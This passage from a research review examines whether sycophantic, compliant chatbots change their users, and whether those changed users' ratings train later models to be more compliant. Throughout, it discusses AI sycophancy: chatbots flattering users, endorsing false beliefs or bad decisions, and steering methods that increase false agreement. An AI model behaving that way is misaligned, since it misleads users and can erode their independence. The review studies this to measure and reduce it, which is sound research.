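The title's claim that sycophancy "promotes dependence" goes further than these results. People trusted the approving chatbot more and expected to use it again, but they might respond the same way to a good doctor. One conversation is too short for anyone to find a chatbot hard to give up. The results could be early signs of dependence, but they would look the same if most people later lost interest.

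These trials are stronger evidence that people reward answers that side with them. Claude conversations flagged as disempowering had high approval partly because the definition tended to select users who didn't object. In the trials, researchers assigned the answers at random, and people still gave higher ratings to the chatbot that sided with them. In the live chat, the gap was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. Judging from the reported margin of error, ratings within each group had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Leaving ties aside, a random person whose chatbot sided with them would then give a higher rating than a random person whose chatbot criticised them about 59% of the time. Training can amplify even a modest preference like this.

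*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people for longer, with 12 sessions over three weeks and questions every week. The reported effect was on how people felt about interacting with other humans. This is still an attitude, but it is closer to dependence than an intention to return is, because a chatbot becomes harder to give up if friends seem like hard work.

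### Heavy use and loneliness

A randomised trial can include non-randomised results, which are easy to misread. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or open conversation.

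The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. These are mostly self-reported attitudes and habits. According to the October 2025 version of the paper, none of the assigned conditions made a significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers had not assigned how much anyone used it.

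That pattern has several possible explanations. Long conversations with a chatbot might leave less time for friends and make people lonelier. Lonely people might have more free evenings and more reason to talk to a chatbot. Or something else might cause both. If someone's relationship ends in the second week, they may talk to ChatGPT for hours and feel lonelier by the fourth, whatever ChatGPT does. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start helps rule out the second explanation but not the third.

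*OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, MIT Media Lab's summary of the work, describes more complicated results. Impersonal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially among heavy users. Comparing heavy users across the assigned topics isn't quite a randomised comparison, because the topic may affect who becomes a heavy user. If personal topics kept lonely people talking and impersonal topics kept busy professionals talking, the two groups of heavy users would have differed from the start.

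The summary also says that people with a stronger tendency towards attachment, and those who saw the AI as a friend, were more likely to have bad outcomes. It says the study can't show whether personal factors like these, or length of use, caused the outcomes. These factors may still help a company identify which users to check on.

Because all participants used ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether four weeks of use made people more or less lonely than they would have been without it. If every version had made people equally dependent, comparing the versions would have shown no difference. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' single-session group comes closer to a group without AI, but its members were not randomly assigned to it.

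The trial could also easily have missed a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between conditions, because it had only about 330 people in each of the three modes. A more important gap for the question of dependence is that no one randomised the amount of use. Researchers could limit half of a group of heavy users to a few minutes a day for a month and see whether they became less lonely, or found the limit hard to keep.

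### Taking the help away

Someone can become dependent on an AI without feeling attached to it. A person who has a chatbot write every difficult message to their partner may feel nothing for the chatbot and still lose the ability to write those messages themselves. To test for this, researchers have to take the AI away and see what people can do.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes several randomised trials. In the reading comprehension trial, 85 people had help from an AI and 83 were in a control group. The researchers then removed the AI and gave both groups three final problems.

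People who had used the AI solved an average of 76% of those three problems, compared with 89% in the control group. They also skipped more problems, about 8% of them. The experiment was small, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 23 percentage points, assuming scores varied equally in both groups. But earlier experiments in the same paper found a similar drop on mathematical problems.

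This result comes closest of any in these trials to measuring lost ability. It records what people did, and because they were randomly assigned, a tendency for weaker readers to rely on AI can't easily explain it. The researchers also excluded anyone who failed a test problem, so participants in both groups had shown they could solve this kind of problem.

It is less clear what they had lost. They are unlikely to have lost a skill during a single experiment. They might have tried less hard because working alone now seemed slow, or done worse because, unlike the control group, they had not warmed up on the task. The higher rate of skipping fits a loss of persistence better than a loss of skill.

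Both could lead to dependence over time. If people give up sooner without AI, they practise less, and their skill may decline. The experiment tested only the first step, soon after the AI was removed, so it doesn't show whether the difference lasts until the next day or grows with months of use. Reading comprehension also has little in common with apologising to a partner, where a person may not know that they are doing badly.

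A chatbot answer that finishes the task is more compliant than one that gives a hint, and raters may well prefer it. If finished answers reduce persistence more than hints do, rewarding compliance would also reward help that leaves people less able to work alone. A trial would need to compare the two kinds of help to test this.

### What changed users would tell the next model

These trials show that a chatbot's behaviour can change its users, at least briefly. For the loop to occur, those users must also give different feedback as a result. The trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues offers unusual evidence on this, because the same people rated the same chatbot up to 20 times.

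In that trial, people found the warmer versions more engaging, but the gap shrank by 62% over the month. A company that trained on ratings from the twentieth conversation rather than the first would therefore have less reason to make its next model warm, which would weaken the loop.

Although their ratings declined, people who used a warmer version for a month were more likely to say that they would seek AI companionship in future, while a single session had no such effect a month later. If people acted on this intention, a company that judged its models by return visits would see growing demand for warmth, which could strengthen the loop even as the lower ratings weakened it. But the researchers measured only what people expected to do, not whether they came back.

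The ratings may also have changed without people's preferences changing. Each person used only one version of the chatbot, so they had no other version to compare it with. As people got used to it, a warm chatbot may have seemed less remarkable and a cold one less odd, which would move both ratings towards the middle. People offered both versions might still have picked the warmer one.

In one of the studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 US adults described a personal situation, briefly discussed it with three chatbots, and said which they preferred. One chatbot was sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, but participants weren't told which was which. Giving people this choice before and after a month with one kind of chatbot would help to show whether using it had changed what they wanted.

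AI may have already changed a trial's participants before they give their first ratings. A third of the participants in Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily, so some of the change expected from the loop could have happened before the trial began.

None of these trials retrained a model on feedback from the people it had changed, so none tested the whole feedback loop. Part of the loop could be tested without new participants. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues collected about 37,500 ratings of how engaging their chatbots were. Researchers could train one reward model on the first week's ratings and another on the fourth week's, then have both score the same set of new answers. If the second model scored warm answers lower, the difference would show how much a month of use changes what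 the next model learns.

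## Experiments on whether commanding an AI changes how people treat others

The trials on dependence mostly measured effects on the user, so they provide little evidence about norm leakage, in which people who get used to being curt with chatbots become curt with other people. Four sets of experiments have measured how people treat or judge someone else after an encounter with an AI. All four found a change for the worse, but only one recorded people telling an AI what to do.

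### Writing a caption with a machine

In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024) gave people two and a half minutes to work with a partner on a funny caption for a photo. They told some people, chosen at random, that the partner was an AI and others that it was a person called Alex. Both partners were GPT-4, with slightly different instructions so that Alex would write like a human. Immediately afterwards, everyone rated the caption "Im bearly full!" [sic], supposedly written by another participant called Taylor, on a ten-point scale.

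People who thought they had worked with an AI gave Taylor lower ratings. The effect size was 0.24 in the first study. In the second, it was 0.24 for a rating that Taylor would supposedly see and 0.21 for a private one. The two studies recruited 1,261 people in total. The main analysis of the second study used only the 526 of its 761 participants who passed a comprehension check, but including everyone gave similar results.

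This kind of effect size is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If ratings had a standard deviation of two points, 0.24 would be a difference of about half a point. Assuming bell-shaped ratings, a random person from the AI group would rate Taylor lower than a random person from the Alex group about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. If Taylor needed a minimum rating that half of the Alex group would give, about 40% of the AI group would give it. Taylor would hardly notice this in a single rating, but it could matter to job applicants if a manager read all their letters after a morning of using a chatbot.

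People were also more demanding and instrumental in their conversations with the supposed AI, and showed less warmth. They asked it for more captions and wrote fewer themselves. But they were no less polite, so they adopted only part of an instrumental style.

Tey and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the harsher ratings. Other people found the captions from the two groups equally funny, so Taylor wasn't competing with better jokes in one group than in the other. Both groups were also equally convinced that Taylor was human. But the researchers randomised what people believed about their partner, not how they spoke to it, so that belief could have made people demanding and, separately, made them harsh. A more direct test would assign people to be curt or courteous to the same AI and then compare how they treat somebody else.

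### Playing with a bot, then with a person

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Across two experiments, 4,171 US adults played ten rounds with a computer program. Some knew it was a bot, and others thought it was a person. They then played ten rounds with a real person, with only new instructions and a quiz question in between.

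In the first experiment, the odds that someone cooperated with the new person were 0.48 times as high after a known bot as after a supposed human. In the second, they were 0.74 times as high. If people otherwise cooperated 60% of the time, a ratio of 0.74 would mean a fall to roughly 53%. (The ratios come from a model of individual players, so the gap between group averages is probably smaller.)

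The second figure is more trustworthy. The first experiment paired people who had just played a bot with each other, so each could make the other less cooperative. These people were also more likely to suspect that their new partner wasn't real. The second experiment paired people regardless of whom they had played before, and the difference in suspicion disappeared.

Both figures adjust for how often each person cooperated in the first ten rounds. This makes them an imperfect test of norm leakage, because a habit of defecting against the bot would show up in those rounds and the adjustment would remove some of its effect. People reported less empathy for a bot before the game started, and accounting for this moved the ratio from 0.74 to 0.82, so lower empathy explained part of the remaining difference.

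The program's strategy also mattered, whether people thought it was a bot or a human. Some programs played tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Others always cooperated, always defected or chose at random. In the second experiment, people who had faced tit for tat cooperated more with the next person than those who had faced random choices, but this benefit disappeared by the fifth round. The benefit from a program that always cooperated disappeared by the third. The drop in cooperation after a program that always defected appeared more slowly and lasted until the end.

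Of the bots in these experiments, the one that always cooperated is most like a compliant chatbot, because it gave people what they wanted however they behaved. People exploited it more than they exploited a supposed human who played the same way. Yet they then treated the next person better, at first, than people whose partner had chosen at random did. This counts against the idea that a compliant machine by itself teaches people to take without giving back. The tit-for-tat bot is closer to the model with social limits that Gu and colleagues propose, and its benefit lasted slightly longer, which weakly supports their remedy. But people only pressed buttons in this game, the bot couldn't talk, and people couldn't give it orders.

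### After unfair treatment by an AI

In the first game of *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2024), an AI or a human divided money or tasks unfairly, and participants had to accept the result. In the next game, participants could give up some of their own reward to punish a person who had acted selfishly towards others. The researchers count this as prosocial because the punisher makes a sacrifice to uphold fairness.

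| Experiment | Participants | Punished after an unfair AI | Punished after an unfair human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 11.7% | 18.7% |
| 2a, a year before ChatGPT's release | 401 | 77.8% | 87.7% |
| 2b, a year after it | 521 | 74.2% | 84.4% |
| 3, with real stakes and a different kind of first game | 1,004 | 64.0% | 77.4% |

The later experiments added a fair third player to the second game, which may be why both groups punished so much more often. The gap between the groups was 7 to 13 percentage points in every experiment, and familiarity with chatbots seems to have had little effect on it. Zhang and colleagues found that people blame an AI less than a human for the same unfairness, which makes them want to punish the next wrongdoer less.

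As Harrell and Traeger point out, nobody in these experiments dealt with a neutral or generous AI. So the results can't show whether the unfair AI made people indifferent or the unfair human made them indignant. They also have little to do with an instrumental style, because an AI that treats people unfairly is more like an extractive product than a compliant one, and someone who doesn't punish a cheat isn't being curt with anyone.

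### When machines seem to have feelings

In Kim and McGill's *AI-induced dehumanization* (2024), participants watched a video or read a description instead of interacting with an AI, and answered questions about other people later in the same survey.

In the first study, 195 people saw a humanoid robot either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance attributed more of a mind to it. They were then more willing to support treating workers badly, such as by replacing factory meals with shakes or housing staff in tiny capsule rooms (3.04 against 2.64 on a seven-point scale, an effect size of 0.38). Kim and McGill argue that when an AI appears to have feelings, people see machines and humans as more alike, which makes the machine seem more human but also makes other people seem slightly less human.

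Two later studies measured choices with real consequences. In one, 280 people read that AI was either very good or rather poor at understanding emotions. They then rated an average person on a scale from 0 (an object) to 100 (a fully developed human). The rating was 78 among those who read that AI was very good at this and 83 among those who read that it was rather poor. Both groups then read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose between an Amazon and a Costco gift card that they might win. In the first group, 65% chose Amazon, compared with 52% in the second. In the other study, 331 people read about a customer-service assistant and could donate a 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for human staff. About 37% donated if the assistant adapted to customers' emotions, compared with about 50% if it only summarised their details.

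The effect reversed when the dancing robot also had X-ray and infrared vision. People then saw others as more human, presumably because the robot was so obviously unlike a person.

This makes it hard to know how to design a chatbot that protects its users' manners. Harrell and Traeger expect that more humanlike robots might increase empathy and therefore cooperation. In Kim and McGill's studies, machines that seemed to have feelings made people care less about workers. Both could be true, since the first concerns how people treat a partner in a game and the second concerns how they think of people in general. But a company that made its chatbot seem more sensitive to encourage kindness in its users could make them less kind.

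### From a short experiment to the loop

The experiments differ in ways that matter for the loop.

| Experiments | Contact with the AI | How the AI behaved | Compared with | When others were affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tey and colleagues | 2.5 minutes of chat | Helpfully, in both groups | A supposed human | Immediately |
| Harrell and Traeger | Ten rounds of a game | Four fixed strategies | A supposed human | Over the next ten rounds |
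| Zhang and colleagues | One decision | Unfairly | An unfair human | In the next game |
| Kim and McGill | None, only a video or text | Not applicable | A less emotional AI | Later in the survey |

None of these experiments shows that the effects last until the next day. Tey and colleagues suggest that a "cool down" period might help before an important judgement, which would make sense if the effect is a passing mood. Their design couldn't have detected a lasting habit, because they randomly assigned people who had all used AI more than once or twice. If a year of chatbot use had made some of them treat others worse, those people would have been equally common in both groups. The effect was no larger or smaller among more experienced users.

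Three of the four experiments compared an AI with a human partner. Outside the laboratory, someone who asks a chatbot for a caption might otherwise have worked alone. If talking to a person makes people generous for a few minutes, Taylor's lower ratings could reflect the absence of that benefit rather than harm from using the AI. A third group that wrote captions without any partner would help distinguish these explanations.

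The experiments also didn't vary how developers had trained a model. Tey and colleagues kept the model almost the same and changed only what people believed about it. If just knowing that a partner is an AI makes people harsher, a more compliant model needn't make them harsher still. An effect that is the same for every AI, however deferential, adds nothing to the loop gain, though it might still be bad for Taylor.

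Even the harsher ratings might not affect a later model. Suppose annotators became half a point stricter about everything after using chatbots. If they compared two answers, the stricter standard would apply to both and cancel out. If they rated answers with a thumbs up or down, they would approve of fewer answers of every kind. Neither change would favour compliant answers unless people had also become less tolerant of being asked a question or told no, which none of the four experiments measured.

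### Keeping machines and people apart

People talk differently to machines than to other people. According to the review *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, they may send chatbots more but shorter messages, and swear more. *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* compared how school-age children and adults spoke to a smart speaker and to a person. Both groups used a higher pitch and drew out their words when talking to the smart speaker.

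This suggests that even children have a separate way of talking to devices, which is some reason to doubt that they will start to order people around. The evidence is limited, though, because it concerns pitch and timing rather than manners. Having two ways of talking also doesn't stop one from affecting the other. The caption writers spoke differently to the AI and to Alex, and their judgement of Taylor still differed afterwards.

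Parents began worrying that commanding an AI makes children ruder before research had established whether it does. *Should robots be polite?* describes how public debate about manners towards artificial agents led to demands for a politeness feature, which a developer eventually introduced. Those demands show that people were worried, but they do not show that children had become ruder. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning families to have such a feature on or off and observing how the children ask other people for things.

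*Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, a critical review, says it is unclear whether behaviour towards AI assistants affects how people treat each other. It points out that insulting a chatbot doesn't hurt it, so the comparison with abusing customer-service staff depends largely on whether the behaviour carries over to people.

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation*, had three people and a bot play a game where players contribute to a common pot. They conclude that cooperation depends on the bot's behaviour rather than its identity. This result is mainly about how people act around a bot, but it conflicts with Harrell and Traeger's finding that people cooperate less as soon as they know a partner is a bot. The findings may differ because a group with two other humans feels more like a human group.

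Some people might even practise patience with AI. In Harrell and Traeger's first experiment, people eventually cooperated more with a bot that always defected than with a supposed human who did the same. They may have been tolerating the bot or trying to coax it into cooperating. Either way, the next person did not detectably benefit, because cooperation fell by much the same amount after playing a bot, whatever strategy the bot had used.

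### What a study over months would have to measure

Gu and colleagues suggest comparing a deferential model with a less deferential one. The experiment could run for six months with two versions of the same underlying model. One would carry out bare commands without comment, and the other would ask for missing information and object civilly to rudeness. A third group would get no new chatbot. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of compliance, and comparing each with the third would show whether either version was worse than no new chatbot.

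The researchers would first need to check that the compliant version made people's prompts terser. They could then collect real messages that participants sent to colleagues, friends and partners before, during and after the six months. Judges who didn't know which version each person had used could score how often people softened a request, explained it, or put things right after a misunderstanding. *No person is an island* (2023), a paper on employees who work with AI, looked at consequences both at work and after work. A study of manners should do the same, because someone may be brisk in the office but considerate at home.

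Researchers should also ask the people participants interact with how they are treated. A partner might notice a change that judges couldn't detect in a text message, or might find the shorter messages pleasant. These reports would be most useful if the people giving them didn't know which version of the AI was in the house, but that would be hard to arrange.

Measuring how people treat others at several times after a session would help separate a habit from a passing mood. If people were curt in the ten minutes after a session but not the next morning, a short break would be enough to protect others. If they were still curt a month after losing access, the change would be more durable. To connect this with later models, researchers would also have to check whether people's ratings of compliant answers had changed.

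Such a study would have to be large. Detecting an effect size of 0.24 with 80% probability takes about 270 people in each of two groups. If the effect were half as big in ordinary life, it would take about 1,100 in each. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues kept most of their 2,028 participants for a month, so a study of this size is feasible, though expensive. A harder problem is that people who let researchers read their messages may write them more carefully.

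## How to separate the loop from sycophancy and ordinary preference learning

A chatbot may be more compliant than its predecessor because it learned from people whom earlier models had changed, because it became more sycophantic, or because it moved closer to what people wanted all along. These explanations imply different patterns in who gives what feedback, so an experiment could tell them apart.

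### What each explanation predicts

Sycophancy is a trait of the model, so a tester should be able to find it in a new user's first conversation. If sycophancy explains the rise in compliance, the newer model will agree with more false beliefs and endorse more bad decisions than the older one, but it won't be more likely to write a finished message when the user has expressed no opinion to agree with.

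Under ordinary preference reinforcement, training moves the model closer to what new users already wanted. If most new users prefer being given a finished message to being asked a question, training on ratings will produce more finished messages. Whether the raters had used a chatbot for a day or for two years would make no difference, because using one wouldn't have changed what they like.

If the loop is operating, people who have spent months with a compliant model ("exposed" users) should rate the same answers differently from comparable people who haven't. Training a model on exposed users' ratings should also make it more compliant than training it on the other group's ratings.

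| Test | Sycophancy alone | Ordinary reinforcement alone | The loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new user's first conversation | More unwarranted agreement | Answers closer to what new users want | Answers more compliant than new users want |
| Requests with nothing to agree or disagree with | No change | More compliance, if new users like it | More compliance |
| Exposed and unexposed users rate identical answers | No difference | No difference | Exposed users favour compliant answers more |
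| Copies of a model trained on each group's ratings | No difference | No difference | The copy trained on exposed users' ratings is more compliant |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people chose among three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Training on such choices would both give people more of what they already want and make the model more sycophantic. The loop could add to this if constant agreement made people want even more agreement. A realistic experiment therefore measures how much each process contributes.

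The first conversation alone can't identify the loop, because training can exaggerate a slight majority preference and make a model more compliant than new users want, even if nobody's taste changes. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes loops caused by unbalanced training data from loops caused by changed preferences, and notes that bias can appear even if preferences never change. For example, a chatbot that rarely asks questions will collect few ratings of questions, however much people might have liked them.

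*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared how a series of models replied to the same 60 opening messages. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the replies for agreement and flattery, and neither rating showed a substantial upward trend over time. This makes sycophancy a weaker explanation for any general rise in compliance across those models. The result is much weaker evidence against the loop, because the ratings didn't measure compliance and developers such as OpenAI had begun testing models for sycophancy before release.

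Learning people's preferences can also look like sycophancy when those preferences are opinions. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) turned survey questions into chat prompts and built training data for 13 demographic groups, always marking the group's most common position as the better answer. A model trained on such data would agree with most of the group's members because it had learned their views. To test whether it also panders to individuals, a member of the group could state the minority view. A model that had only learned the group's preferences would keep its position, while a sycophantic one would switch.

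### Randomising the users and retraining the model

The most decisive experiment would change users' experience at random and then train models on their feedback.

1. Researchers build two versions of the same chatbot. One supplies whatever the user asks for, and the other asks questions first and sometimes leaves part of the work to the user. Both are equally accurate and equally likely to agree with a false belief.
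2. They randomly assign people to one version for six months.
3. Before and after the six months, everyone compares identical pairs of answers without knowing which chatbot produced them.
4. The researchers train one copy of an original model on each group's later comparisons, using the same number of comparisons and the same settings.
5. They test both copies on a fixed set of prompts that didn't appear in the training.

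Both copies have to start from the same original model. If the exposed group's copy started from the compliant chatbot they had been using, it would be more compliant before it learned anything from them.

In the mathematical illustration, which uses invented rates, the original model gives deferential answers 30% of the time. Training it on new users' feedback raises this to 38%, while training it on habituated users' feedback instead raises it to 53%. Of that 23-point rise, 8 points are ordinary reinforcement, because feedback from people who had never used the model is enough to produce them. The other 15 come through users' changed habits. A researcher who compared only the 30% model with the 53% model couldn't separate the two effects.

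A real trial would probably find a smaller gap, because the less compliant chatbot may change people too. If it gives deferential answers 10% of the time, the illustration's equations imply that the share of its users who favour deference would rise from 10% to 15%. Their feedback would then produce a model that defers 42% of the time, and the copies would differ by 11 points instead of 15. Comparing both groups with a third that gets no new chatbot would reveal the missing 4 points. Ratings from before the trial also help, but they can't account for changes that affect everyone during those six months, such as a popular new model from another company.

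The experiment also trains one copy entirely on exposed users' ratings, which overstates their influence on a real product. If exposed users gave 40% of a company's feedback and new users gave the rest, the exposed users' changed habits would add about 6 points in the illustration.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) carried out the retraining step with other groups in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate answers from a shared pool, then trained separate copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. Copies trained on contrasting groups' ratings differed by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points on toxicity or emotional awareness. Six months with a chatbot might change people's ratings by less than these groups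 differ, so 15 points is probably optimistic.

Ali and colleagues also found that technical choices mattered more than who gave the ratings. For example, training on all the raters' conflicting judgements reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's judgement. If researchers processed the two groups' ratings even slightly differently, they could mistake the resulting difference for an effect of exposure.

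### Making the two groups' ratings comparable

When people rate answers, they often reward qualities that nobody asked them to judge. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to imitate human ratings favour longer answers, and that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. A finished message is usually longer and more assertive than a question, so exposed users who had only come to like long answers would seem to like compliance. To prevent this, researchers could include some short finished messages and some long, confident replies that ask the user to do part of the work.

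Both groups should also see exactly the same question. In an experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), changing only the question's wording brought people's choices closer to a pattern the researchers had picked in advance. That experiment had just nine people per condition, but keeping the wording identical takes no extra work.

People's ratings also depend on what they think the ratings are for. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Participants who learned that their choices would train an AI to make offers changed their behaviour to encourage fair offers, even if they couldn't benefit from the training. The change persisted when they played again, although the researchers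 had told them that their choices would no longer train anything.

In WashU's news article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool cautions that the team didn't ask about motives and that people may have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Whatever the motive, telling only one group that its ratings would train a model could create a difference unrelated to chatbot use. Participants have a right to know how researchers will use their data, so both groups should get the same explanation.

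A large number of ratings can give a false sense of precision when the ratings are correlated. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an example of 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, where ratings within each group have a correlation of 0.1. Their ratings contain about as much information as those of 48 independent people. The same formula applies when one person gives many ratings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 55% to 60% in how often people pick the compliant answer, researchers need about 1,530 independent comparisons in each of the two groups being compared. If each person makes 50 comparisons with a correlation of 0.1, researchers need about 9,000 comparisons from roughly 180 people in each group.

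Two copies of a model can also end up different by chance. Researchers could check for this by splitting one group in half at random, training a copy on each half, and comparing the copies. If they differed as much as the copies from the main groups did, the main result wouldn't be evidence of the loop.

### Scoring false agreement separately

A deferential answer can do what the user asks, endorse what the user believes, or both. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that an overall sycophancy score measures how much a model agrees but not why, and that some behaviour that resembles sycophancy, such as politeness, can be helpful. The trial therefore needs a separate score for false agreement.

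In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) identify sycophantic agreement by checking whether the model repeats the user's claim and whether that claim is true. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model agrees, this counts as sycophantic agreement only if the model answers 6 when nobody suggests an answer. Without that check, a model that is bad at arithmetic would look sycophantic. Agreeing with a user who says the answer is 6 counts as genuine agreement.

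Vennemeyer and colleagues used steering vectors, the technique from the trial of warm chatbots, to increase sycophantic agreement while barely affecting genuine agreement or praise. A developer that removes a chatbot's compliments therefore can't assume it has also removed false agreement.

Personal advice rarely has a correct answer to check against, so a tester could instead describe the same quarrel in two separate conversations, once from each partner's point of view. If the model tells each partner that they were entirely right and the other was entirely wrong, at least one of those answers is unwarranted.

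Suppose that the copy trained on unexposed users' feedback and the copy trained on exposed users' feedback both agree with false beliefs 12% of the time. The first gives deferential answers 38% of the time and the second 53%. The extra deference would then consist of something other than false agreement, such as writing messages without asking questions. If false agreement rose too, sycophancy would be part of what users changed by exposure had passed on to the model, and it should be counted as part of the loop.

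The fixed prompts should also include ordinary requests for help and notes about the user, because standard sycophancy tests missed much of the harmful behaviour that models learned from simulated users.

### Testing one part at a time

Smaller studies can rule out particular explanations without retraining a model. One would vary agreement and compliance independently by giving each participant one of four chatbots. For the person who can't attend the wedding, the chatbots might behave as follows.

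| | Endorses the decision | Questions the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the message | Says that missing the wedding is fair and supplies the text | Says that the partner may be hurt, but supplies the text |
| Leaves the writing to the user | Says that missing the wedding is fair and asks for a first draft | Says that the partner may be hurt and asks for a first draft |

If people came to rely more on both chatbots that write the message, whatever those chatbots say about the decision, compliance would be the likely cause. If people came to rely more on both chatbots that endorse the decision, sycophancy would be the better explanation.

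These chatbots are harder to build than the table suggests. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* found that leaving out instructions to agree wasn't enough to make a chatbot neutral, and used a second step to remove validating language from its replies. Researchers could check such versions with *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which asks people how sycophantic a chatbot seems and scores uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement separately. In one test of the scale, the less sycophantic chatbots scored higher for uncritical agreement in personal conversations (3.04) than in moral ones (2.39), so a version that seems neutral on one topic may not seem neutral on another.

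Another partial test holds the model fixed and measures how its users change. In the three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, the chatbots kept the same model and instructions throughout and retained nothing from earlier conversations. People felt slightly more understood over time by both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbot, with a steeper rise for the sycophantic one. No other rating taken after each session increased. In Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' trial of warm chatbots, people felt less understood as the weeks passed. The chatbots behaved differently, so both results may be right, but neither trial found that people's overall approval grew with use.

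Following the same people also rules out the possibility that average ratings changed because different people gave them. It still requires a control group, because people change their answers for many reasons. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Over periods of up to two weeks, people changed their answer to the same question about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult. In Glickman and Sharot's much simpler task, people who reconsidered a judgement about faces without seeing anyone else's answer changed it in 3.97% of trials.

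If such changes are only noise, about as many should move towards the compliant answer as away from it. If the loop is operating, there should be a lasting shift towards compliance that is larger in the exposed group. Researchers should therefore look at the direction of the changes as well as their number.

Dropout can create a false shift in preferences. Of the 1,410 people in the kidney study, 404 gave valid responses in at least three sessions and 132 in all five. If people who disliked compliance were more likely to leave a chatbot trial, the remaining group would seem to have grown fonder of it. Researchers should pay people to complete the final ratings even if they have stopped using the chatbot, and include those ratings in the results.

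To study the loop, it is better to give each version of a chatbot to a separate group than to have everyone try both in turn, because a lasting effect from the first chatbot is what researchers want to measure. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) had participants try versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot one after another, and its researchers acknowledge that talking to one version may have affected how people saw the next. Of the 106 people who answered the first survey, 13 completed the study.

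A company could look for similar changes in its own annotators, but it would have to consider their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stressful annotation work may make people favour immediate, unconditional validation. They predict that this preference would grow with exposure to distressing content, but stay stable if training were only reinforcing a general taste for warmth. If ratings didn't drift after researchers accounted for topic, model version and rating instructions, that would count against their hypothesis. They have not yet tested it, and the most direct test needs rater records that only companies hold. If annotators did change, a company would need to know how much each person used chatbots outside work before attributing the change to chatbot use.

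### Taking the chatbot away and asking again

Removing the chatbot at the end of a trial shows which changes persist. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three experiments in which people classified images with help from an AI that made systematic errors. After the help ended, they still made more errors than people who had worked alone. In two of the experiments, they kept misclassifying the kind of image that the AI had got wrong.

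In a trial of the loop, participants could rate the answers again after a month without the chatbot. If exposed users still preferred compliant answers, the change in their taste would be lasting. If the preference had faded, it might only have been an expectation that depended on regular use. The loop could still operate in that case, because companies collect user feedback mostly from current users.

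Testing people without the chatbot is more important for identifying dependence. Researchers could ask people to write a difficult message unaided, have judges compare it with one they wrote before the trial, and record how hard people found it to stop using the chatbot. Someone who comes to prefer having the chatbot write their messages but can still write their own has changed their preferences without becoming dependent.

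The researchers could also ask users whether they endorse their reliance, ideally before they start using the chatbot, while they use it, and after they have gone without it for a while. Suppose a person says at the start that they never want a machine to write to their partner, approves of it after five months, and is embarrassed by it a month after stopping. A single survey in the fifth month would have recorded only the approval, though even all three answers don't settle which judgement should count. If the person instead approved all three times and could still write unaided, there would be little reason to call their reliance dependence.

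### When sycophancy looks like attachment

Some outcomes that researchers want to study are hard to measure without also measuring sycophancy. One example is a parasocial relationship, which is a one-sided attachment. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested whether an AI judge could recognise such attachments in conversations with chatbots and block them.

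The researchers had Claude write 30 conversations of 20 messages each. In ten, the user formed a parasocial relationship with the chatbot. In another ten, the chatbot was sycophantic but no such relationship developed, and the last ten contained neither. Claude Opus 4.1 then read each conversation and judged five times after each message whether the relationship was parasocial. The researchers compared three rules for how many of the five judgments had to be "parasocial" to block a conversation.

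| Votes needed | Parasocial conversations blocked | Sycophantic conversations wrongly blocked | Other conversations wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
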